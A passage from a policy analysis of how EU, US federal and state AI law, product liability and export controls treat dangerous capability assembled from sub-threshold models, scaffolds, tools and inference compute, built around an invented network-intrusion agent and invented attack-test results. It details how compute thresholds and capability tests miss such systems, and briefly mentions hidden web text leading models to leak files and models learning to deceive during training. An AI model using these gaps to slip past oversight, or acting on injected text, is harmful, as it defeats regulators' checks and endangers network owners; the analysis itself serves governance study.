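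Model expansion starts with a small trained model, adds new parameters and trains the larger result. Suppose a developer used 8×10^24 FLOP in total to produce a model this way. If the method saved 20% of the compute, the model would match one trained from scratch with 10^25 FLOP, and if it saved 76%, the model would match one trained with 3.3×10^25. The Commission's instruction to include the compute behind existing weights prevents the developer from counting only the second stage of training, but it doesn't adjust for the efficiency gain, so the expanded model would stay below the threshold.

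The omission of inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model, matters most to the assembler. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. On mathematics and coding problems, 100,000 to 1,000,000 times the normal amount can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase. If the first estimate held for the assembler's task, the 8×10^24 FLOP model could perform like one trained with 8×10^26 FLOP, well above every threshold.

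Pistillo and Villalobos suspect that few developers will use this gap because every request becomes so expensive. The expense would deter companies with many customers, but not an assembler who needs far fewer requests. If a normal request costs one cent and one with a thousand times the computing power costs $10, the daily bill for a service that handles ten million requests a day would rise from $100,000 to $100 million. An assembler examining 500 networks with one request each would pay $5,000.

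The proposed correction is also hard to apply. It would convert excess inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the model's total. But once a developer publishes an open-weight model, users choose how long to run it. The same model could be above the threshold on one person's computer and below it on another's, and the developer would have no way of knowing.

### Scaffolds, tools and several models

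Pistillo and Villalobos mention scaffolding as a subject for further research but give no estimate for it, and they don't discuss what happens when several models work together. The compute totals in current law don't include scaffolding or combinations of models either. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers. An assembler who writes a scaffold and connects a scanner is building that kind of application.

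SB 1047, which was vetoed, came closer to covering combinations. Its "covered model derivative" category included a copy of a covered model "that has been combined with other software", which describes an agent system quite well. But the original model still had to take more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, or be a heavily fine-tuned version of such a model. A scaffold around an 8×10^24 FLOP model would have remained outside the bill however capable the system became.

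In the EU, a provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can contest the model's classification by arguing that it doesn't match the most advanced models. The Commission strongly advises the provider to include information such as the model's expected tool use. Providers of models below the threshold don't have to make this argument.

Whether the training compute of several models is added together depends on how they are combined. If a developer merges the weights of two models, each trained separately with 6×10^24 FLOP, the Commission's annex requires it to add the two figures, which gives 1.2×10^25. If someone instead keeps the models separate and has them exchange messages through a scaffold, each remains at 6×10^24. The second arrangement could be more capable, particularly if the models have different strengths, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a skilled agent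 and a weaker model with dangerous biological knowledge.

A legislature could require assemblers to add up the training compute of every model in a system. This would cover the pair of models, but it would also cover a translation service that sends each document to whichever of two models knows the language better. Officials would have to decide whether ten copies of one model count once or ten times. The model was trained only once, but ten copies working in parallel can do more than one. In either case, the total would be a poor measure of capability, because two models that duplicate each other's work could have the same total as two that complement each other.

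### Training compute as a first filter

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they only need to identify which models to examine. Pistillo and Villalobos describe them as a simple but imprecise way to select potentially dangerous models for closer attention, such as tests and incident reports. A developer whose model is selected by mistake loses some time and money. In the EU, the developer can then present evidence that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, although the Commission won't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. A threshold that selects 20 models from a million is useful even if half of the 20 turn out to be harmless.

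This defence is weaker for models the filter misses, because nobody examines them and finds the mistake. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, Sara Hooker objects that many techniques improve performance dramatically without adding to training compute. Almost everything the assembler does fits that description. Sandra Wachter (2024) objects that a threshold encourages developers to keep models just below it without making them less dangerous. This criticism has less to do with combinations, because the assembler didn't train the model and needn't care about the threshold. An ordinary developer may have chosen 8×10^24 FLOP because that was all it could afford.

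Correcting the compute count for every technique would soon make the threshold useless as a filter. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest separate adjustments and don't propose combining them. If a legislature did combine them, using a factor of 10 for reuse, about 4 for expansion and 100 for inference, the EU threshold would fall from 10^25 to about 2.5×10^21 FLOP. That is one fortieth of the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission generally starts to consider a model general-purpose. This may exaggerate the correction, because the savings may overlap, but it also leaves out scaffolds and tools. Converting those into compute would require something like Davidson and colleagues' compute-equivalent gain, which depends on software that the model's developer may never have seen.

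An early version of SB 1047 covered models trained with enough compute that they could reasonably be expected to match, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This would have accounted for better training methods without a separate adjustment for each one. The legislature dropped the clause from the final bill, and the clause compared only individual models, not combinations of components. The AI Act gives the Commission a more flexible power to change the threshold and add benchmarks as technology develops.

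For combinations, a compute threshold works best as a filter if a dangerous system needs a model that only a few companies can train. AISI's long cyberattack tests gave some evidence that it does. If so, officials could examine the few models above the threshold, ideally with good scaffolds and tools attached. The filter fails if an assembler can do enough harm with a model below the threshold and more time. No law requires anyone to test such combinations, so regulators may not find out when that becomes possible.

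The enforcement powers follow the same division. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these rules. The requests went to providers of general-purpose models, so an assembler who has not trained a model is unlikely to receive one.

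The California Legislature acknowledged part of this problem in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

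## Capability tests and the line between model and system

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so a legislature might prefer to test its abilities directly. But someone has to decide whether to test the bare model or an agent built around it, because the two can get very different results. The EU's AI Act regulates models and systems separately, and often makes different companies responsible for them.

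### Models and systems in the AI Act

Article 3(1), which *AI Agents Under EU Law* quotes in full, defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy. The system infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many downstream systems.

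According to Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory introduction, a model isn't a system on its own but becomes one when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. In the running example, the downloaded file is a model, and adding the scaffold is enough to make it a system. Connecting the scanner afterwards may add much more capability, but it doesn't change the legal category.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) finds the boundary between model and system ambiguous, which makes it hard to tell who owes which duty. It proposes defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, fine-tuning changes the model, while connecting a scanner changes only the system. The Commission's one-third test for modified models could therefore apply to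 the fine-tuning but never to the scanner, even if the scanner added more capability.

| What the Act regulates | Who is mainly responsible | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Model provider | Technical documentation and copyright policy | Already in force |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Model provider | Also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | Already in force |
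| System that interacts with people or generates content | Mostly the system provider | Disclosure and marking of AI content | From 2 August 2026, with some later dates |
| High-risk system because of its use, such as recruitment | System provider, with some duties for the deployer | Risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk system because it is part of a regulated product | System provider, with some duties for the deployer | Largely the same, sometimes through product law | From 2 August 2028 |

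The high-risk dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus mentioned earlier. High-risk duties would otherwise have started on 2 August 2026. Most high-risk systems on the market before the new dates remain exempt until their design changes significantly. The regulation gives no example involving tools, so it is unclear whether connecting an existing agent to a new tool would end the exemption.

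An agent usually contains a regulated model and is itself a regulated system. If an assembler builds an agent on another company's model, each company has its own duties, and a customer who uses the agent has others. The Digital Omnibus generally makes the Commission's AI Office the only supervisor when the same company or corporate group makes both the model and the system. When the two come from unrelated companies, national authorities usually supervise the system while the Commission supervises the model, so there may be no single authority responsible for judging the combination as a whole.

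### When tools count towards a model's classification

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission says in its preliminary answer on them that a model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether it counts as a model with systemic risk.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act covers models above 10^25 FLOP, but it also lets the Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data and the types of input and output. The AI Office cites point (e) of the annex for autonomy and tool use, and Recital 111 refers to "the tools it has access to".

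The Commission could therefore designate the 8×10^24 FLOP model even though it is below the compute threshold. This is the closest that the EU's model rules come to covering combined capability, but the recital leaves unclear whose tools count. If any tool that a user could connect counts, the criterion doesn't help to distinguish models, because nearly every recent language model has access to the same tools. If only tools that the developer supplies count, the assembler's scanner is irrelevant.

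Designation would also put the new duties on the model's developer. The developer could test the model with a scanner attached and report serious incidents, but it has already published the weights and can't control the assembler's copy. The assembler, who didn't train the model, would have no new duties.

The Digital Omnibus added "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a list of codes for the organisations that check high-risk systems. The term falls under a code for emerging technologies that don't fit elsewhere on the list. This code helps establish which organisations are qualified to check an agent, but it does not affect whether the agent needs checking.

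### Intended purpose and Article 25

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. According to Mayer Brown, this is the use its provider intends, as stated in instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The listed high-risk uses include biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border control.

An assembler who builds a system and puts it into service under their own name is its provider from the start. Article 25 deals with people who take over a system that someone else has already supplied. An integrator, importer or customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing any of the following:

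- putting their own name on a high-risk system
- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
- changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

Suppose a company sells a general office agent that reads files and sends emails. An employer connects it to a folder of job applications and has it rank the candidates. Because recruitment is a listed use, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the duties in the fourth row of the table.

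The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 would make it harder for a seller to avoid the high-risk rules by stating no particular purpose. According to Mayer Brown, the guidelines treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses. A seller can still avoid the rules by excluding those uses in the documents.

The exclusion also affects what the original provider must supply under the amended Article 25. Normally it must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing, but it has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the seller's terms could therefore leave the employer with all the provider's duties but without the documents needed to fulfil them.

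The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the suppliers of its models and tools, and the Digital Omnibus makes breaches punishable by fines. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. The developer of an open-weight model probably could not sign an agreement with everyone who downloads it.

These rules do little about the assembler's network tool. Breaking into networks isn't a listed high-risk use, so the assembler could state that purpose truthfully and still be outside the high-risk rules. *AI Agents Under EU Law* advises providers to start with an inventory of what an agent does, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. The assembler's inventory would describe the danger well but wouldn't bring the system into the high-risk category.

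### How a capability test works

A capability threshold doesn't depend on a declared purpose. Suppose a law covers any model that can break into a simulated company network and copy a protected file in at least 50% of attempts. Choosing this task requires judging which harm matters and how closely a simulation resembles it.

The testers next choose a scaffold, tools and a token budget, then run the model repeatedly and count its successes. They compare the success rate with the threshold to decide whether the model is covered. The results below are invented, and every row uses the same model.

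| Test set-up | Successes in 40 attempts | Success rate | Covered at 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with no scaffold or tools | 0 | 0% | No |
| Simple loop, network scanner and 2.5 million tokens | 12 | 30% | No |
| Improved scaffold, scanner, exploit tools and 50 million tokens | 26 | 65% | Yes |

The difference between the last two rows is unlikely to be due to chance. With 40 attempts, the approximate 95% confidence intervals are 16% to 44% for the simple loop and 50% to 80% for the improved scaffold. The model's legal status is therefore indefinite until someone specifies the set-up. Earlier evidence suggests that the token budget may matter more than the scaffold's design, so a rule that specified a scaffold but no token budget would still be incomplete.

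Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that cybersecurity suits a legal threshold because the results are relatively objective. The model either exploits a real flaw or it doesn't. The argument is good when the model succeeds, because one success proves that the combination works, but a failure shows only that this model failed with these tools and this budget. The article also acknowledges that a model's behaviour depends on fine-tuning and on the other systems it connects to.

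Capability tests can also miss rare successes. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 67% chance (0.99^40) of failing all 40 attempts in a test, if the attempts are independent. An assembler who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. At the average of $10 that AISI reported for a long test run, those attempts would cost about $3,000. A law could instead use the probability that an attacker with a given budget succeeds at least once. That probability would reflect the actual danger more closely, at least where failed attempts don't alert the victim.

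### Elicitation, safety margins and retesting

The rules for elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's abilities, determine how much a capability threshold covers. The EU's most detailed elicitation rules are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that providers can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Providers of systemic-risk models who sign the relevant chapter commit to up-to-date elicitation, for example by adjusting scaffolds, tools and inference compute. Their elicitation should at least match both what realistic misusers could achieve and the scaffolds and tools the providers expect in normal use.

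By that standard, the test in the first row of the table is inadequate, because a misuser can easily write a loop and download a scanner. The test in the second row might be adequate if the likely misusers have little money or skill. The provider would need the test in the third row if it expects better-equipped misusers. The standard therefore requires the provider to predict who is likely to misuse the model, as well as measure what the model can do.

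The code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. Suppose the testers expect outsiders to raise the success rate by up to 25 percentage points. They could then lower the threshold from 50% to 25%, which would cover the model because it scored 30% with the simple loop. The lower threshold would also cover some models that never reach 50%, no matter who uses them.

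Signatories must update their reports to the AI Office when a model's capabilities or circumstances change materially, and generally every six months for their most capable models. If outside improvements added 4 percentage points a month to the simple loop's 30%, the model would reach 50% after five months, and a retest at six months would come a month late. The retest would also have to include those improvements, some of which may be private.

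Company frameworks have used similar methods. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covered models and also agentic systems that substantially advanced the capability frontier, and it called for tests with the best available scaffolds. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force during 2025 required a full reassessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation improvements. The second trigger allowed for a model becoming more capable without a new training run.

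A company can rewrite its own framework and has a commercial interest in the result of its tests. Still, companies don't always set thresholds too high for their models to reach. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) describes OpenAI's Astra as the first model to reach the company's highest cybersecurity risk threshold.

The EU code and the two company frameworks apply to companies that develop leading models, which limits how well they cover combined capability. Nobody has promised to test the assembler's system, and the model's developer may not have signed any commitment.

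### The classified US benchmark

The US executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process and set the cybersecurity capability threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

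Under the order, developers can ask the government whether a model they are developing qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, and *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026) finds no penalty for a developer that opts out. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, which may have made refusal look riskier.

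The order's threshold applies to AI models. A separate section mentions agents and directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for crimes such as unlawful access to data. The government can examine a model before release and prosecute a person after an intrusion, but the order has no procedure for examining the system that someone builds with the model in between. The NSA may well test models with scaffolds and tools, but the public can't check because the process is classified.

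Officials showed companies the resulting framework in August 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two terms. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be interpreted as restricting them after release. *SCOOP: Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials were considering whether to include open models later.

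This reported definition narrows the order's capability threshold. If a closed model and an open one got the same score on the benchmark, the order would cover only the closed one. The assembler's model is therefore excluded regardless of its capabilities.

One argument for leaving open models out of the framework is practical. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy describes the framework as a way to cooperate with developers before release. Hoefer argues that it was never going to be the right tool for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, whose developers have little reason to volunteer. That is a fair point about foreign companies, but it doesn't justify leaving out an American developer that is willing to take part.

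Testing for combined capability before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can still restrict or withdraw a closed model after a bad result.

### What accuracy costs

A good capability test is more accurate than a compute threshold because it can account for almost everything the assembler adds. It can show that a cheap model becomes dangerous when given a scanner and a large budget, or that an expensive model is bad at breaking into networks. This advantage depends on testers choosing realistic combinations, and secrecy makes their choices hard to judge.

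There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, since developers could train a model to do well on published tasks, or to fail them, and a realistic attack test might teach attackers something useful. Secrecy about the rest of the procedure is harder to justify. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Mitchell quotes, accepts that the government may need to classify the benchmark but sees no good reason to hide how the programme works.

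Companies also have trouble planning around the framework. Officials didn't let them photograph or scan the final version, and one source told Axios that the definition of a frontier model amounted to "you know what I mean". Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports concern that companies outside the briefings may not take part because they know too little about it. Hale's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (2026) describes a legal challenge by the nonprofit Protect Democracy.

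Public test reports would help outsiders judge the government's methods without seeing the tasks. But Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to pause its public reports while agencies implemented the order.

At $10 an attempt, 40 attempts with one set-up would cost $400, although skilled staff and a realistic simulated network would cost far more. Testing every combination would be impractical, but testers don't need to if a few good scaffolds perform about as well as the rest, as METR's comparison suggests. Tools are harder to sample, because one specialised program could supply the missing step in an attack.

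Delay also has drawbacks. Hayes and colleagues point out that the public may wait more than 30 days, because companies often release a model to trusted partners first. If the new model fixes a security flaw in the old one, customers may be exposed to the flaw for another month. Thirty days is also short compared with the time outsiders will have to experiment after release.

Testers can't try a tool that nobody has written yet, however much money or time they have before release. Suppose a model fails every test of dangerous capability in March, and in September someone publishes a program that makes one difficult step of a network attack routine. The March result was correct, but the model is now dangerous when combined with the program. A safety margin helps only if the testers guessed roughly how much such a program would add to the model's capability. Retesting can correct a bad guess,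 but someone must notice the new program, connect it to the old model and have the authority to act on the result. Under the US framework as reported, no one has that authority over an open model already in circulation.

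## Rules that attach to the company

A company that trains leading models usually also builds scaffolds and tools for them, and often runs the resulting agents on its own computers before any customer sees them. A legislature could therefore impose duties on the company without specifying which model or system is dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the main case for this approach, which they call entity-based regulation, in the paper the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, published in July 2025.

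### The case for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the way developers now build powerful AI. A system often joins several models with other software and hardware, so its abilities depend partly on the scaffold and on the computing power that runs it. AISI's later experiments with larger token budgets support this premise. Developers also split tasks among many small models working in parallel. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that hundreds of small models together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less compute to train.

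A regulator therefore can't find all the risk by examining models one at a time. Some of it has nothing to do with a model's properties. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. If the developer uses a model to trade on financial markets, the risk depends partly on the other software, staff and strategies involved.

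Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a better model-based trigger won't solve the problem. Nobody has found a technical measure that works better than training compute, and a trigger based on dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. Rules on use come too late for some risks, because a model may learn during training to deceive people, before it has users who could notice.

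Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should use a fairly stable measure, such as annual spending, to decide which developers to regulate, and should address each developer's activities as a whole. US drug regulation applies mainly to individual products, because a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier through something the manufacturer does later. Many financial rules depend on the size or type of institution, because a bank's safe product can become risky overnight if the bank's internal processes fail. They consider a widely used AI system closer to the bank's product, since its safety depends on continuous monitoring.

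The reasoning works well for a company that combines the components itself. It is weaker for the running example, where the developer published a model and lost control of it, and somebody else supplied the scaffold, the scanner and the purpose. The risk there may not come from the developer, even if it doesn't come from the model alone.

### A trigger of $1 billion a year

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration. A legislature could choose another amount, count only spending on computing power, or combine the two. They estimate that five to ten US companies build frontier systems and expect this group to change much more slowly than the models do.

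This approach helps regulate combined capability because officials no longer have to decide what counts as a new model. A company might have to report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found in its models or systems. It might also have to report any decision likely to increase capability substantially, including a decision to put an existing model into a new system. A laboratory that connected a scanner to last year's model and found that the combination could break into networks would then have to tell the government, even though it had not trained a new model.

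The sample wording, however, counts only spending on activities "intended to develop or train" advanced models, so a company that spent $1 billion a year on scaffolds and tools for other developers' models might never reach the threshold. A legislature worried about combinations would need to count that spending too.

### Revenue conditions in California and New York

Enacted law has moved partway towards this approach. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the act, defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer whose annual gross revenue, together with its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The company must also have trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold, so the revenue condition only narrows the group selected by training compute.

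New York originally defined large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's revenue test. Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Large developers in California must publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks, secure unreleased model weights and govern themselves. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are useful for detecting combined capability because a developer's staff are often the first to run a new model with good tools and a large budget.

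New York has similar duties and adds a form of registration. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer must file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. A privately held company must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Large developers also share the cost of the office that administers the act. The office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, the businesses that Ball and Ramakrishnan take as their model. But the penalties are small for companies of this size. The amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

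Both acts deal with combinations in their definition of catastrophic risk. They exclude harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute to it. By implication, the harm can count if the model did contribute, for instance by planning an intrusion that an ordinary scanner helped carry out. But the acts require the framework to cover only the company's frontier models. An equally dangerous agent that the same laboratory built entirely from its smaller models would fall outside the framework, though Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal could cover it.

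They discuss a mixed design of this kind, in which the trigger depends on the model and the duties on the company, and call it a possible intermediate step. California may yet revise its version. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions so that the heavier duties fall on "well-resourced" frontier developers. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify that it does. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report on implementing the act, still lists which companies to cover among California's open design questions.

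### Which assemblers the law reaches

The table uses invented figures to compare the billion-dollar trigger with the states' heavier duties. It includes a bank and a new laboratory because tests based on revenue and on research spending can produce different results.

| Assembler | Annual revenue | Annual spending on model development | Trained a model above 10^26 FLOP? | Billion-dollar trigger | Heavier state duties |
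|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratory building its own agents | $20 billion | $10 billion | Yes | Applies | Apply |
| New laboratory funded by investors | $40 million | $2 billion | Yes | Applies | Do not apply |
| Bank building agents on purchased models | $50 billion | None | No | Does not apply | Do not apply |
| Small company joining open components | $5 million | None | No | Does not apply | Do not apply |
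| Anonymous user | Unknown | None | No | Does not apply | Do not apply |

The large laboratory meets every condition. It also knows most of what a regulator would want to know, because it trains the model, writes the scaffold and runs the tests. The small company meets none of the conditions, even if its system is just as capable. Lowering the revenue threshold to $1 million wouldn't bring the company under the law, since it still wouldn't have trained a frontier model. If a legislature also removed the compute condition, the law would apply to a vast number of ordinary businesses. No dollar threshold works for the anonymous user, because officials don't know whose accounts to examine.

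A large developer might try to evade the rules by dividing its research among subsidiaries so that each spends less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who defend such rules, make a good case that courts and regulators already know how to look behind corporate structures, for instance with common-control tests in banking, and that the few companies at the frontier would find it hard to hide. Their argument does not cover companies that really are small.

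Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may miss dangerous systems behind the frontier. They would keep special rules for leading developers even if dangerous capabilities spread widely, because those developers' systems will also pose risks. For everyone else, they admit that "we do not have any very good answer". Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models. California's legislature also left out smaller companies, to avoid burdening those behind the frontier.

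Another defence is that leading companies can give early warning. In AISI's long attack simulation, the best open-weight model was almost seven months behind a comparable commercial one. If a large laboratory tested its model with publicly available tools and reported the results, officials might have several months to prepare before small assemblers caught up. That depends on the laboratory testing realistic combinations, and on only a few companies being at the frontier. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that many more companies might reach it if progress came to depend less on very large initial training runs. Regulators could then no longer rely on knowing which developers to watch.

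### Capability spread over many companies

In the cases discussed so far, one company or person has owned the finished system. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider a case in which nobody does. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans routinely perform. Under their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, this ability may first appear in a network of less capable agents with complementary skills.

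Their small-scale example is a financial report. Agent A divides the work. Agent B searches for news and company filings, Agent C extracts the figures, and Agent D writes and runs code to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

If one laboratory owns all four agents, a company-based law can treat them as part of a single business. But if four unrelated companies each own one agent and earn $200 million a year, none reaches the $500 million threshold, even though together they earn $800 million. A lower threshold would cover all four, but each would report on its own agent, perhaps without knowing what the others were doing. New York's definition of a person includes a "group of persons acting in concert", which might fit companies that planned the system together. The definition fits less well if their agents just buy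 services from one another at a posted price.

The company that runs Agent A seems the natural one to regulate because its agent sees the whole task. But Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork could form without a central coordinator if agents can find and hire each other directly. Shared standards for connecting agents to tools and to each other, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, would make this easier. There might also be no clear moment when the network becomes generally capable. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone.

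This is a hypothesis about future networks, and Tomašev and colleagues did not test it experimentally. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) takes up their idea and describes a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system. Spera's three-node proof shows that such a gap can exist, but nobody has measured how large it is in real networks.

Tomašev and colleagues propose controlled markets in which each agent has a cryptographic identity linked to a verified legal owner, and a tamper-resistant record lets investigators trace harm back through a chain of transactions. They argue that a network built this way might be easier to govern than a single powerful model, since its interactions happen in the open. For liability, they point to corporate law, which can hold a firm responsible as a single entity instead of its individual employees. The comparison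 is only partly convincing, because a loose network of agents lacks a corporation's registered officers and money that a court can reach. A market operator could partly fill this gap by requiring owners to register and pay a deposit, but agents trading elsewhere would escape these requirements.

### When the maker of a harmless part must warn

US product liability law can sometimes hold the companies behind a combination liable, though normally only after somebody is hurt. The component parts doctrine appears in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential summary of the law that the American Law Institute published in 1998. Under section 5, the seller of a component is liable for harm from the finished product if a defect in the component caused the harm. The seller is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the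 product's design and the integration created a defect in the product that caused the harm.

A seller who merely supplies a sound part is otherwise not liable, because liability would force suppliers to investigate every product that other people made with their parts. Applied to AI, the doctrine would protect a toolmaker who published a scanner and never heard from the assembler. A model developer whose engineers helped a customer design an agent would be more exposed to liability.

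The US Supreme Court considered a duty to warn in *Air and Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). Manufacturers had supplied the Navy with equipment, such as pumps and turbines, that needed asbestos insulation or asbestos parts to work. They delivered much of it without asbestos, which the Navy added later. Two veterans developed cancer, and their families sued. The manufacturers argued that they owed no warning about parts they hadn't supplied, while the appeals court had imposed a duty whenever a manufacturer could foresee the combination. By six votes to three, the Supreme Court rejected both positions and required a warning when:

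- the manufacturer's product requires incorporation of the other part
- the manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses
- the manufacturer has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger

The decision binds courts only in maritime cases, and state law varies. In 2012, California's Supreme Court generally refused to hold manufacturers liable for other companies' asbestos parts. In 2016, New York's highest court imposed a duty to warn on manufacturers whose products needed another company's part to function as intended.

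The *DeVries* test would do little about the assembler's network tool. The scanner works without a language model, so its maker would owe no warning about the combination. The scaffold does need a model, but a general-purpose scaffold is unlikely to be dangerous in its intended uses. A warning also helps only users who don't understand a danger, but the assembler knows what the system can do, and the people at risk are strangers whose networks the assembler might attack.

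A better candidate would be a company that sells a scaffold for office work and leaves customers to connect their own model. Suppose the company knows that hidden text on a web page can make most models send out private files, and that its customers are unaware of this. If a court extended *DeVries* to software, the company might have to warn them. But US courts disagree about when software counts as a product, and product liability law usually doesn't cover purely financial losses.

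New York's RAISE Act gives victims no right to sue for violations, though it leaves their other legal remedies intact. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. In a lawsuit over an assembled system, the developer could blame the assembler, whom the victim may be unable to find.

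## Export control catch-all clauses

Product liability law usually applies after somebody is hurt, but export officials have to decide before goods ship, when the goods often look harmless. A weapons programme can buy furnaces from one company and electronics from another, then combine them in a factory that neither supplier sees. Since the early 1990s, many governments have dealt with this through catch-all clauses, which require a licence for an unlisted item because of its known or suspected end use or end user.

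### How a control list reaches parts

The EU's control list covers more than 1,800 dual-use items, meaning items with both civil and military uses, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Most entries set technical parameters. For example, the list covers many thermal cameras but excludes certain uncooled models that record no more than nine images a second. Exporters can check these details on a data sheet, and manufacturers sell slower versions partly because they are easier to export.

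A buyer could defeat such a list by ordering a controlled machine in pieces. Many US entries therefore also cover parts "specially designed" for a listed item, a phrase that section 772.1 of the export regulations defines in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions of terms as used in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2019). The definition first catches items and then releases some of them. It catches an item that meets either of these conditions:

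- its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function described in the list entry
- it is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a listed item

The second condition is extremely broad and would cover every screw in a fighter aircraft. A part therefore escapes if any of the following is true:

- officials have already classified it under an entry that doesn't use the phrase, or as unlisted
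- it is a screw, washer, spring, wire or similar minor part
- it has the same function and performance as a part of an unlisted product already in production, and an equivalent shape and fit
- its developer meant it for both listed and unlisted products
- its developer meant it for general use, with no particular product in mind
- its developer meant it only for unlisted products, or for those and products under light anti-terrorism controls

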